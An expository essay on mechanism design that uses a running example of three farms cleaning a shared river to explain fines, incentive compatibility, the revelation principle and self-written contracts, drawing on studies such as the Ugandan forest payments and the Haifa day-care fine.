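# How contracts and auctions make self-interested agents cooperate

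## The problem a designer starts from

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others choose. A game theorist usually takes the rules as given and works out how self-interested players will behave under them. In mechanism design, the designer starts from a desirable result and looks for rules under which self-interested players will bring it about. The players, or agents, can be people, firms, governments or machines. Economists have applied the method to auctions, the regulation of monopolies and the funding of public works. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey accompanying the economics prize for Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, also describes everyday cases in which everyone wants a job done but would rather someone else did it, such as farmers splitting the cost of a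 drainage system or adult siblings splitting the care of their parents.

### Three farms on a river

Three farms draw water from the same river, and each has a stretch that it could clean. Cleaning a stretch costs the farm that does it 6. The cleaner water is worth 4 to every farm on the river, the one that did the work included, so 6 of cost buys 12 of benefit. A farm's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of its neighbours clean:

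| | Neither neighbour cleans | One neighbour cleans | Both neighbours clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farm cleans | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| The farm does not clean | 0 | 4 | 8 |

In every column the bottom number is larger by 2, because a farm that cleans spends 6 to get back 4. Not cleaning is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do. All three farms follow it and each gets 0, although each would get 6 if all cleaned. That makes the river a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. If there are n farms, and each one that cleans pays c and gives every farm a benefit of b, the dilemma arises whenever c lies between b and nb, as 6 lies between 4 and 12 here.

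A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. On this river, the only Nash equilibrium is that nobody cleans. *Welfare* is the sum of all the payoffs. It is 0 when no farm cleans, 6 when one does, 12 when two do and 18 when all three do, so the *efficient* outcome, the one with the highest welfare, is for all three farms to clean.

If two farms clean and the third does not, the third gets 8 and the other two get 2 each. The free rider would lose 2 by cleaning too, so it will not agree to do so for nothing. But if the other two each promised it 1.5 to clean, it would end up with 9 and they would each get 4.5. This is a *side payment*, a *transfer* that players offer each other. A transfer is any payment between agents, or to or from the designer, that depends on actions, results or reports. When transfers are possible, a larger total can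 leave everyone better off, so designers aim for the largest total.

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that fixes what agents may do or report, and what outcome and payments follow. For example, a rule could require any farm that leaves its stretch dirty to pay 3, which the other two divide. Skipping the work would then save 2 but cost 3, so cleaning becomes dominant even though the farmers' preferences have not changed. Hurwicz (2007) notes in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* that a legislature can change the rules directly, but can change the players' payoffs only through the rules.

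This fine satisfies *budget balance* because the other farms receive whatever one farm pays, with no outside subsidy and no money left over. A reward of 3 for cleaning would create the same incentive, but an outsider would have to pay 9 when all three farms clean. Sometimes the designer has to use the reward anyway because of *limited liability*, which means an agent can receive payments but can't be made to pay, as when a farm has no cash to cover a fine.

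A farm will accept the fine only if the contract meets the *participation constraint*, which requires that no agent does worse by joining than by staying out. A farm inside the scheme gets 6. If the scheme lapses whenever one farm refuses, a farm that refuses gets 0, so everyone joins. If the other two go ahead without it, the fine still makes them clean, and the outsider gets 8. Whether the contract meets the constraint therefore depends on what happens when a farm refuses. Giving everyone a veto creates another problem when values are private, because each agent can then hold out for better terms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this is arguably why French villages, which required unanimity for such projects, were much slower than English ones to drain their marshes.

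When agents move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that an agent would not carry out. Suppose the farm at the top of the river chooses last and can also tip slurry into the water, at a cost of 1 to itself and 5 to each farm below. It threatens to do so unless both neighbours clean. If they believe the threat, they clean and get 2 each, since a neighbour that refused alone would get 4 − 5 = −1. The top farm does not clean and gets 8. No farm gains by changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if a neighbour did refuse to clean, tipping the slurry would cost the top farm 1 and bring it nothing. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every later stage of the game, which rules out such empty threats.

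### What the designer cannot see

The fine works because somebody can tell whether a farm has cleaned its stretch, but often nobody can. A farm may clear the visible bank and leave the bed as it was, while the designer has only a reading of the water downstream, which a storm can spoil as easily as a farmer's neglect. This problem is called *hidden action*, or moral hazard. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) describes it as a situation in which private actions affect the probabilities of the outcomes, and says it occurs in insurance, in employment and wherever one person delegates decisions to another.

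With *hidden information*, by contrast, the designer may see whether a farm has cleaned, but only the farm knows what the work cost or what clean water is worth to it. Economists often call this adverse selection. The textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* separates the two problems by timing. In a hidden-action problem, the parties know the same things when they agree to the contract, and one then does something the other cannot observe. In adverse selection, chance first determines something that only one party knows, such as the farm's costs. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, says the designer must obtain obedience in the first case and honesty in the second. Many real situations involve both problems.

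A regulator who relies on farms to report their cleaning costs must give them a reason to be honest. Suppose these costs vary from farm to farm, and the regulator offers to refund whatever cost a farm claims, up to 8. A farm with a true cost of 6 claims 8 and keeps the difference. Suppose instead that the regulator asks each farm for its cost, has every farm that reports a cost below 12 clean, and pays each of those a flat 8. The report now affects only whether the farm cleans, not how much it is paid for cleaning. A farm that cleans gains 4 from the water and 8 from the regulator, so it wants to clean exactly when its cost is below 12 and cannot gain by lying. The second scheme is *incentive compatible*, which means that honest reporting is each agent's best choice. Here it is best whatever the others report, but a weaker sense of the term requires only that it be best when the others are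 honest. The scheme is also efficient, since a clean stretch is worth 12 to everyone on the river combined, but it does not balance its budget.

### Who collects the fine

Every scheme so far depends on the money changing hands. Hurwicz argues that even a Nash equilibrium can need policing. By definition, nobody gains by leaving the equilibrium, but the definition counts only the moves that the rules allow, and a real agent can also break the rules. Under the fine, a farm can clean, which leaves it 2 worse off than doing nothing did before; leave its stretch dirty and pay 3; or leave it dirty and refuse to pay. If refusing has no consequences, the farms have no more reason to clean than they had before the fine. Hurwicz calls the game that includes the illegal moves the "true game", and considers enforcement successful when the outcomes of that game make the illegal moves less attractive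 than the legal ones.

The enforcer is also a self-interested agent. If an inspector will look away for a bribe of 1, the farm saves 1 by bribing him instead of cleaning. Someone must then watch the inspector, and someone else must watch the watcher, which seems to require an endless chain of guards. Hurwicz thinks the chain can end in several ways. Voters can throw out the officials who supervise corrupt inspectors. Three guards can watch one another in a circle, provided that being watched makes them honest. Some officials have standards that rule out corruption. He admits that his evidence is "casual empiricism", and he offers Prohibition as a case in which enforcement never worked. Whether enforcement will work is therefore an open question in each application, and even a payment rule that looks flawless on paper depends on the institution that collects the money.

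### The revelation principle

A designer could write more rule books for the river than anyone could check, using sealed bids, rounds of haggling, votes or menus of contracts. The *revelation principle* makes checking them all unnecessary. A *direct* mechanism just asks each agent for its private information. For any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome, with honest reporting as an equilibrium.

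The proof is short. Call an agent's private information its type, t. Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, in which agent i with type tᵢ sends the message sᵢ(tᵢ), and let h be the rule that turns everybody's messages into an outcome. Now build a new mechanism that asks each agent for its type, computes the message the agent would have sent, and applies the old rule:

h\*(t₁, …, tₙ) = h(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)).

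If an agent of type t claims to be of type t′, the new mechanism submits s(t′) on its behalf. If the agent gained from this lie, it could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending s(t′) instead of s(t), and s(t) would not have been its equilibrium message. So no agent can gain by lying, and honest reports lead to the same outcome as in the old mechanism.

The river refund is an example. Farms collect 8 by overstating their costs, and the equivalent mechanism that induces honest reports also pays them 8, so the regulator saves nothing. The revelation principle helps identify the limits of what any mechanism can achieve, because if no direct mechanism with honest reports can reach a result, no other mechanism can either.

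Myerson works this out for a single sale. A seller values an object at either 0 or 80, and a buyer values it at either 100 or 20. Each value is equally likely and known only to its owner. A mediator proposes that they trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, at the price halfway between the two values. A seller whose value is 0 sells for 10 or 50 if he admits it, for an expected profit of 30. If he claims 80, he sells only half the time, but for 90, so he expects 45 and does better by lying. A seller whose value is 80 has no reason to lie, because claiming 0 would make him sell at a loss.

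To restore honesty, the mediator has to make claiming reluctance less profitable. In the best plan that treats the two sides alike, an eager seller and an eager buyer always trade at 50. When only one of them is eager, the price is the reluctant side's limit (20 for a reluctant buyer, 80 for a reluctant seller), and the mediator cancels the trade with probability 1/6. The eager seller now expects 33.33 whether he lies or not. As a result, one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both sides does not happen. By the revelation principle, no other even-handed way of bargaining can avoid this loss. The mediator must also keep the reports confidential. An eager seller who learned that the buyer was eager would claim a limit of 80, because he would then expect 66.67 instead of 50.

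Myerson's general version also covers hidden actions. A trusted mediator collects the agents' reports and then recommends an action to each agent. The plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for all agents to report honestly and follow their recommendations. The proof is the same, except that the mediator works out in advance how the agents would disobey as well as how they would lie.

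### What the principle leaves out

A mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium may have other equilibria too. Suppose each farm gets a bonus of 3 only if all three clean. If all clean, each gets 9, and a farm that dropped out would get 8, so they carry on. But if nobody cleans, a farm that started alone would get −2, so nobody starts. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the river may stay dirty under this contract. The double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade at a price in between if the buyer's is higher, has the same problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a finding by Leininger, Linhart and Radner that it has infinitely many equilibria, with welfare ranging from the best attainable level down to zero. In 1977, Maskin asked when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one. One necessary condition is that if the designer's goal selects an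 alternative, it must still select that alternative after preferences change, as long as the alternative hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking. With at least three agents, this condition and another that limits vetoes are together sufficient.

The principle ignores how much information participants must communicate. In the river example, each farm needs to report only one number. If farms could clean to different degrees, and the cost of each degree depended on what the farms upstream had done, an honest farm would have to report a schedule of costs. Hurwicz describes earlier results showing that in some economies, such as those with pollution or other harmful side effects, no finite list of numbers is guaranteed to be enough for an efficient outcome, even if every participant tells the truth and follows the rules.

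The agents also have to understand the game they are playing. In *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering*, Chremos and Malikopoulos (2022) state the usual assumption that every player knows everything about the game and can draw any inference from it. A farmer used to haggling may not meet that assumption. With a true cost of 10 he would gain 2 under the flat payment of 8, but if he pads his figure to 13 out of habit, the regulator passes him over. He loses the 2, and a stretch of river worth cleaning stays dirty. The proof shows that a lie of this kind never leaves him better off, but it takes experiments to find out whether people see that.

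### Where the ideas came from

Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1954 that no system could supply shared goods efficiently, because each person has a selfish interest in pretending to want them less. Hurwicz gave economists a way to examine such claims. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a system of messages with a fixed rule for turning them into outcomes, and in 1972 he added incentive compatibility. His first result with it was that, in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism that meets the participation constraint and makes honesty a dominant strategy can guarantee an outcome that leaves no mutual gains unused.

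Work on auctions had begun earlier. An auction is meant to create value, so nobody could analyse one rigorously until 1950, when John Nash extended non-cooperative game theory beyond games in which one side's gain is the other's loss (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020). In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), William Vickrey imagined a state agency that buys from all sellers and sells to all buyers, on terms that make it most profitable for them to report their supply and demand honestly. The scheme works, but the agency pays out more than it takes in, and Vickrey thought it "highly doubtful" that the full version could ever be justified. He had more hope for sales of single items in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

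Holmström's 1979 paper did for hidden action what these works did for hidden information, by showing when extra evidence about an agent's conduct improves a contract. His Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (2016), starts from what the payer can verify. If the payer can verify the agent's choice, a fixed wage for making that choice is enough. Otherwise, pay has to depend on measured results, which exposes the agent to the risk of bad luck.

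The same starting point applies to the river. If there is no gauge, the designer can't observe even the results and must rely on what the farms report about the water. Because those reports can't be checked against the truth, the designer can use *peer prediction*, which means paying for each report according to how it compares with other agents' reports.

| What the designer can observe | On the river | Instrument that fits | Main difficulty |
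|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | An inspector sees which stretches are clean | Fines or rewards tied to the action | Somebody must collect and pay |
| Only results | A gauge downstream measures the water | A contract that pays on measured results | Luck moves the results as well |
| Neither costs nor values | Each farm alone knows its cost, or what clean water is worth to it | An auction to buy the work or sell permits; for a shared project, charges that depend on everyone's reports | Payments may not balance |
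| Reports nobody can check | Farms describe the water and there is no gauge | Peer prediction | Agents may agree on the same false report |

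## Fines and rewards when actions can be observed

### How large the fine must be

When everyone can see which stretches of the river are clean, the fine of 3 that a dirty farm pays to its two neighbours is more than enough. What a farm collects from its neighbours' fines does not depend on its own choice, so only its own fine matters when it decides, and any fine f above the 2 that it saves makes cleaning dominant. With f = 3, a farm's payoffs are:

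| | Neither neighbour cleans | One neighbour cleans | Both neighbours clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farm cleans | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| The farm does not clean | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

The top number is now larger by 1 in every column.

In general, the transfer must exceed the most an agent can gain by defecting. On this river that gain is always 2, but in other dilemmas it depends on what the other agents do. Suppose silt from dirty stretches made cleaning harder, so that a farm saved 5 by not cleaning when both neighbours were dirty and 2 when both were clean. With a fine of 3, all three farms would keep cleaning if they were already doing so, but none would start if all three were dirty. Only a fine above 5 would make cleaning dominant.

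*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so a contract that requires a defector to pay the other player 1.5 makes cooperation dominant. In the paper's model, the agents propose such contracts themselves. Enforcing a contract requires knowing who defected, so that the right agent is charged.

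A fine can also be too large once costs differ between farms. If a stretch costs 14 to clean, cleaning it is inefficient because the total benefits are only 12. A fine of 11 would still make the farm clean it, because the farm receives 4 of those benefits itself, so its net cost is only 10. A fine of 8 avoids this because it equals what a dirty stretch costs the other two farms. Each farm then cleans exactly when its own cost is below 12, as it did under the regulator's flat payment of 8. The fine works as a price that the farm with a cost of 14 pays to leave its stretch dirty, which is the efficient result.

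### Random inspection

Checking every stretch every year may cost more than it is worth. If an inspector visits each farm with probability q, a farm that doesn't clean saves 2 for certain and expects to pay q × f. Cleaning is the better choice when

q × f > 2, or f > 2/q.

If farms care only about the average amount they pay, the fine must exceed 8 at q = 0.25 and 20 at q = 0.1. Inspections cost money, while a fine that deters everyone costs nothing, so by this calculation the cheapest scheme would be to almost never inspect and to set a ruinous fine.

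A fine larger than a farm can pay adds no deterrence, so if a farm can pay at most 10, the designer must inspect with a probability above 0.2. If inspectors mistake one clean stretch in ten for a dirty one, then at q = 0.25 the fine has to exceed about 8.9, and a farm that always cleans will still pay it about one year in forty. A larger fine also increases the bribe that a guilty farm would offer an inspector to lie.

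If farms have no cash at all, the designer can promise each one a reward and withhold it from any farm caught with a dirty stretch. At q = 0.25 the reward must exceed 8, for the same reason as the fine. Every farm that isn't caught collects it, so three clean farms cost the designer more than 24 a year. Paying only the farms that an inspector has visited and found clean is much cheaper. The reward must still exceed 8, but on average only a quarter of the farms receive it, so the total is a little over 6 a year.

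### Promises that never fall due

An outsider who wants a clean river may have no power to fine anyone. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) examines what an outsider can do without changing the rules, forbidding actions or taking money from anyone. The outsider can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and the players believe it will pay. The paper also assumes that the outsider can see the players' actions, and that no player uses a strategy when another is never worse and sometimes better.

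In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If they choose the same provider, each gets half of that. The outsider wants to keep them apart, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

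| | Agent 2 chooses fast | Agent 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses fast | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 chooses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

The fast provider is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2). The slow one is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). So they end up in the top right cell, where the outsider owes nothing.

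The promises cost nothing because that cell was already a Nash equilibrium. To make an action dominant, the outsider must promise to cover whatever the player could gain by choosing another action, for every combination of the others' choices, but it pays only for the combination that occurs. The cost of steering players to a chosen outcome is therefore the sum of the most each player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. Monderer and Tennenholtz call a scheme that costs at most k a *k-implementation*, so k can be zero exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

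On the river, each farm gains 2 by stopping when all three clean, so an outsider would have to pay 6 in total to keep them cleaning. The power to fine is therefore worth 6, because it achieves the same outcome without any payment. The promises are more useful alongside the bonus of 3 that each farm gets only if all three clean. With that bonus alone, the farms can get stuck with nobody cleaning. Suppose an outsider also promises 3 to any farm that cleans while at least one neighbour does not. A farm then gets 1, 5 or 9 from cleaning if none, one or both of its neighbours clean, compared with 0, 4 or 8 from not cleaning. Cleaning is always better, so all three clean and the extra promise never has to be paid, although somebody still has to pay the bonuses.

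A promise like this is free only if nobody makes a mistake and the agents don't collude. If both agents in the table agreed to choose the fast provider, they would collect 16 between them instead of 10, at the outsider's expense. Monderer and Tennenholtz also find that zero-cost implementation is in general impossible when players have private information. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) explains that when players, rather than an outsider, can make such promises to one another, they may use them to steer the outcome in their own favor.

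### Paying forest owners in Uganda

From 2011 to 2013, a conservation charity in western Uganda offered forest owners $28 a year for every hectare they left standing, paid at the end of each year. Monitors made spot checks for fresh cutting, and an owner who cut trees lost the payment but faced no other penalty. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the programme as a randomised trial. Public lotteries assigned 60 of 121 villages to receive the offer, and the researchers compared satellite images of all the villages taken before the programme and about a year and a half into it.

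The average owner had 2 hectares of forest and could earn $56 a year in payments, about 5% of average household income. The timber from one large tree brought $20 to $40, according to *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. In the year before the programme, owners had earned an average of $44 from timber products. Most had earned nothing, while the 29% with any timber income had earned an average of $151. The payment therefore exceeded what a typical owner would gain by cutting, but it fell well short of the largest gains.

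In the villages with the offer, 32% of owners enrolled, and 88% of those kept their forest, according to the charity's monitors. Tree cover fell by 4.2% in these villages and by 9.1% in the others. The difference is about 5.5 hectares per village, with a standard error of 2.7, so there is decent evidence of some effect, but its size is quite uncertain. Halving the loss is surprising for a scheme with so few participants. Jayachandran and colleagues suggest that the owners who enrolled would otherwise have cut somewhat more than average, or that other villagers also changed their habits. The mismatch between enrolment and effect could also be due to chance.

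Voluntary payments can easily attract owners who never meant to cut trees, and who then collect the money and change nothing. Jayachandran and colleagues calculate that if the 32% who enrolled had been the owners least likely to cut, the programme would have saved no forest. In fact, enrolment was unrelated to how much an owner was expected to cut, given their circumstances. This was partly luck, because most of those who stayed out had not heard of the programme, did not know what it was about or had trouble signing up. A better-advertised programme might attract a less useful mix of owners.

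Owners could also have moved their cutting elsewhere. The satellite images covered whole villages, so they would have shown cutting on a neighbour's land, and control villages close to the programme lost no more trees than distant ones. The researchers could not check for extra cutting outside the region. The programme probably left some people with no forest of their own worse off, since owners in the programme villages patrolled more and let fewer neighbours gather firewood.

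The size rule implies that owners will go back to cutting when the money stops, and they did. The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018), by a team that included several of the original researchers, examined images from December 2016, three years after the last payments. Cutting had resumed, but the former participants had not cut faster to catch up, so the villages kept the extra forest they had gained. The original estimate assumed that owners would catch up within four years and put the climate benefit at 2.4 times the cost. If they never catch up, the ratio is about 15. *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*, a separate comparison of 268 participants and non-participants in the same programme, also found that the effect on behaviour had disappeared four years after the payments ended, while the earlier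 gains remained.

### Late parents in Haifa

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents were late a teacher had to stay behind with the children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels per child (a little under $3) for parents who were 10 minutes late or more. At the start of week 17 these centres cancelled the fine. The other four never had one. The researchers' counts give these averages for late pick-ups per centre per week:

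| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, fine cancelled | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The study was small, covering only ten centres in one part of one city, but lateness rose in all six centres that introduced the fine.

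The fine was probably too small by the size rule. A babysitter in Israel then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the 10-shekel fine was roughly the market price of the extra care. That explains why many parents kept coming late, but not why more of them started to, because even a small fine makes lateness less attractive. Something else that had been keeping parents punctual must have weakened.

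Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations. One is that parents had feared an unknown penalty. Their contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it, and a parent who was late too often might have worried that the centre would expel the child. By announcing a fine of 10 shekels, the centre seemed to reveal that this was the worst it would do. In the formal version, parents don't know whether the owner is strict enough to expel a child or can only charge a fine, so they keep their lateness moderate. An owner who charges the fine reveals that she is the mild type. Parents still know this after the fine ends, which would explain why lateness stayed high in the last four weeks.

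The second account is about social norms. Parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour, which decent people don't abuse. Once the centre charged for it, it became a service that they could buy as often as they liked. Economists call this *crowding out*, meaning that a payment weakens some other motive for doing the right thing. Gneezy and Rustichini had seen something similar in another experiment, in which students who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than students who weren't paid per answer. But the norm account doesn't easily explain the last four weeks, when the price fell to zero and waiting might have become a favour again. To explain those weeks, they have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

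They also consider that the fine may have moved the centres from an equilibrium where parents are punctual to one where they are late. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for another, so parents may feel free to be late when others are late and obliged to be punctual when others are. The researchers could not tell from the data which explanation was right, and they also accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

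The size of a fine still matters, as the river example shows. Suppose a farmer's conscience, or her fear of what the neighbours might do, is worth 3 to her. Not cleaning saves her only 2, so she cleans without any fine. If a fine of 1 then displaces that motive, she stops cleaning, because she saves 2 and pays only 1. With a fine of 3, she would have kept cleaning. A token fine can therefore be worse than none, but a fine larger than the whole material gain works even if it displaces every other motive. If the designer later cancels that fine and the old motive does not return, the farmer will stop cleaning.

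### Later tests of crowding out

In *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues (2023) looked for such lasting damage in the Ugandan trial six years after the last payment. They let 753 forest owners from both groups of villages choose a package of tree seedlings. The packages ranged from all native trees to all eucalyptus, which grows faster and earns money sooner but harms soil and groundwater. Owners in the former programme villages chose packages with an average of 61% native trees, against 58% in the other villages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also gave nearly identical answers when asked why they would plant native trees. Seedling choices are only an indirect measure of willingness to conserve forest, but some of the owners no longer had any forest by then.

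The Uganda and Haifa cases differ too much for one result to refute the other. The Ugandan owners received a reward under a detailed contract, and most had been cutting trees before it began, so they may have had less goodwill to lose. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) came closer to the day-care question with a laboratory experiment in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*. They paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. One group faced no fine, one a low fine and one a fine proportional to the harm, with any fine going to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three groups.

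That average combined two opposite reactions. Fines made participants who scored as selfish on a measure of concern for others' payoffs more likely to do the work, and made more generous participants less likely to. When Kornhauser and colleagues had the fine go to the experimenter instead of the partner, the generous participants complied more. People apparently see paying the person they harmed as buying permission, but see paying a third party as a punishment.

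This is a problem in the river example, where the fine balances the budget because it goes to the neighbours who suffer from the dirt. If the farms are generous, the designer may do better to send the money outside the group, for example to a charity. The group then loses money only when a farm fails to clean, since nobody pays a fine when every farm cleans.

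## Letting the agents write the contract themselves

The fines, rewards and promises so far came from an outsider. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people involved may not need one. If property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, they should be able to agree on an efficient outcome themselves. In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Suppose the extra grazing is worth 3 to the rancher and costs the farmer 5. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher 4 to keep them at home, and both gain. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he also keeps them at home, so the law changes who bears the cost but not what happens to the crops.

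Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, which appeared in its final form in 2005, turn this bargaining into a game with two stages. First, all players announce at the same time what they will pay one another after each possible combination of actions. Then they play the original game. The promises are binding, everyone knows everyone's payoffs, a court can see what each player did, and contracts cost nothing to write. If the players choose the combination of actions x, player i ends up with

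Uᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) + Σ (tⱼᵢ(x) − tᵢⱼ(x)),

where vᵢ(x) is the payoff in the original game, tⱼᵢ(x) is what player j has promised to pay i after x, tᵢⱼ(x) is what i has promised j, and the sum runs over all the other players.

When only one side harms the other, as with the cattle, Jackson and Wilkie find that Coase was right. His conclusion can fail when both sides choose actions that affect each other and both can make promises.

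### Two people and a shared good

In Jackson and Wilkie's main example, two people (call them Ann and Bob) can each contribute one unit of a shared good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. In this table and the ones that follow, Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Bob contributes | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ann contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Ann does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

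This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without promises neither contributes. If both were contributing, Bob would gain 2 by stopping, and Ann would lose 3. It is therefore worth her while to promise him 2 for contributing, and he has the same reason to promise her 2. With both promises in force, the payoffs become:

| | Bob contributes | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ann contributes | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Ann does not | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

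Contributing is now never worse than holding back, and both contributing is an equilibrium. The two payments cancel out, so the promises cost nobody anything. Coase's argument would suggest this result.

But if Bob is going to promise 2, Ann has a better reply than promising 2 back. She can promise Bob 1.1 for every unit that *either* of them contributes, including her own:

| | Bob contributes | Bob does not |
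|---|---|---|
| Ann contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Ann does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Ann now does better by not contributing, whatever Bob does. Bob can see this, and he contributes because 0.1 is better than nothing. Ann gets 2.9 instead of 2, while total welfare falls from 4 to 3. The plan works because Ann promised to pay Bob if she herself contributes. Bob had offered her 2 to contribute, and having to give 1.1 of it back removes her reason to do so.

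Bob could do the same to Ann, so the two promises of 2 are not an equilibrium once the players can choose their promises. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's *solo payoff* as the most she could secure if only she could make promises. Here it is 3, because Ann could pay Bob just over 1 to contribute, contribute nothing herself and keep almost 3. She can secure this much even when Bob makes promises too, by promising to return whatever he pays her and adding her own offer. Any equilibrium in which both make definite promises would therefore have to give each of them at least 3, or 6 in total. The game never produces more than 4, so no such equilibrium exists. In the equilibria that remain, the players choose their promises at random and the result is inefficient.

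The size of the payoffs matters as well as their order. If there were only two farms on the river, with the same cost of 6 and benefit of 4, each would get 2 when both cleaned. A farm with the sole right to make promises would pay its neighbour just over 2 to clean, leave its own stretch dirty and keep just under 2, so it would gain nothing. Joint cleaning can therefore be an equilibrium when each farm promises to pay the other 2 if it alone doesn't clean. Ann and Bob differ from the farms because their second unit adds only 1 to welfare, compared with 3 for the first, so each would prefer to be the one who doesn't provide a unit.

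### Promises that spoil a good equilibrium

With two players, an equilibrium of the original game survives the promise stage only if it gives each player at least the solo payoff. Sometimes this condition removes a bad equilibrium. If two people get 2 each by meeting at one place and 1 each by meeting at another, only the better meeting place survives, because either person could pay the other to go there. But Jackson and Wilkie also give an example in which the condition removes the best equilibrium, which pays 2 to each player and needs no contract. Two other outcomes in that game pay 3 to one player and nothing to the other, and each player can use promises to steer towards the one she prefers.

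Geffner and colleagues show how one promise can do this in a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Ann goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The efficient outcome, in which Ann swerves and Bob goes straight, is already an equilibrium and gives them 3 in total. Ann prefers the other equilibrium, in which she gets 2 and Bob gets nothing, so she promises to pay Bob 20 if she swerves and he goes straight. This lowers her payoff from that outcome to −19, which is worse than a crash. Going straight is now dominant for her, and Bob has to swerve unless he has made a promise that offsets hers. Ann never pays the 20, just as the outsider in Monderer and Tennenholtz's example never had to pay.

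People outside the game may benefit when players fail to agree. Take a standard model in which two firms each choose how much to produce and a monopoly would earn 25. Jackson and Wilkie's formula gives each firm a solo payoff of at least 20. Together these exceed 25, so the firms can't use such promises to share the monopoly profit, which is good for their customers. Firms that compete by setting prices, however, can use them to share it.

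### Why a third player helps

The results are much more favourable with three or more players. Jackson and Wilkie prove that suitable promises can then support any set of actions that leaves nobody worse off than an equilibrium of the original game. On the river with three farms, each farm gets 6 instead of 0 if they all clean, so the farms can reach the efficient outcome without a designer.

The reason is that with three players, each can make a commitment that no single opponent can undo. Suppose each farm promises 10 to each neighbour if it alone leaves its stretch dirty, which would cost it 20. If there were only two players, the one receiving the promise could cancel it by promising the money back. But with three, a neighbour who wanted to cancel the farm's promise would have to promise back the full 20 while receiving only 10. A farm would also gain nothing by refusing to make the promise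 if the other two responded by leaving their own stretches dirty.

Two players can get the same advantage by bringing in a third party with no stake in the game. Ann and Bob, for example, could solve their problem by giving deposits to an escrow agent who returns them only if both cooperate.

The argument has two weaknesses. With three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, so it may still happen that no farm cleans. It also assumes that players act separately. If two farms work together, they can jointly promise back whatever the third has pledged to them, which brings back the two-player problem.

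### Allowing only one kind of promise

Ann's trick required her to promise a payment that depended on her own contribution. Hal Varian's *compensation mechanism*, published in 1994, doesn't allow that. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) describes how it works in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the first stage, each player names an amount that he will pay the other for cooperating. In the second, both see the offers and choose whether to cooperate. A promise can depend only on whether the other player cooperates.

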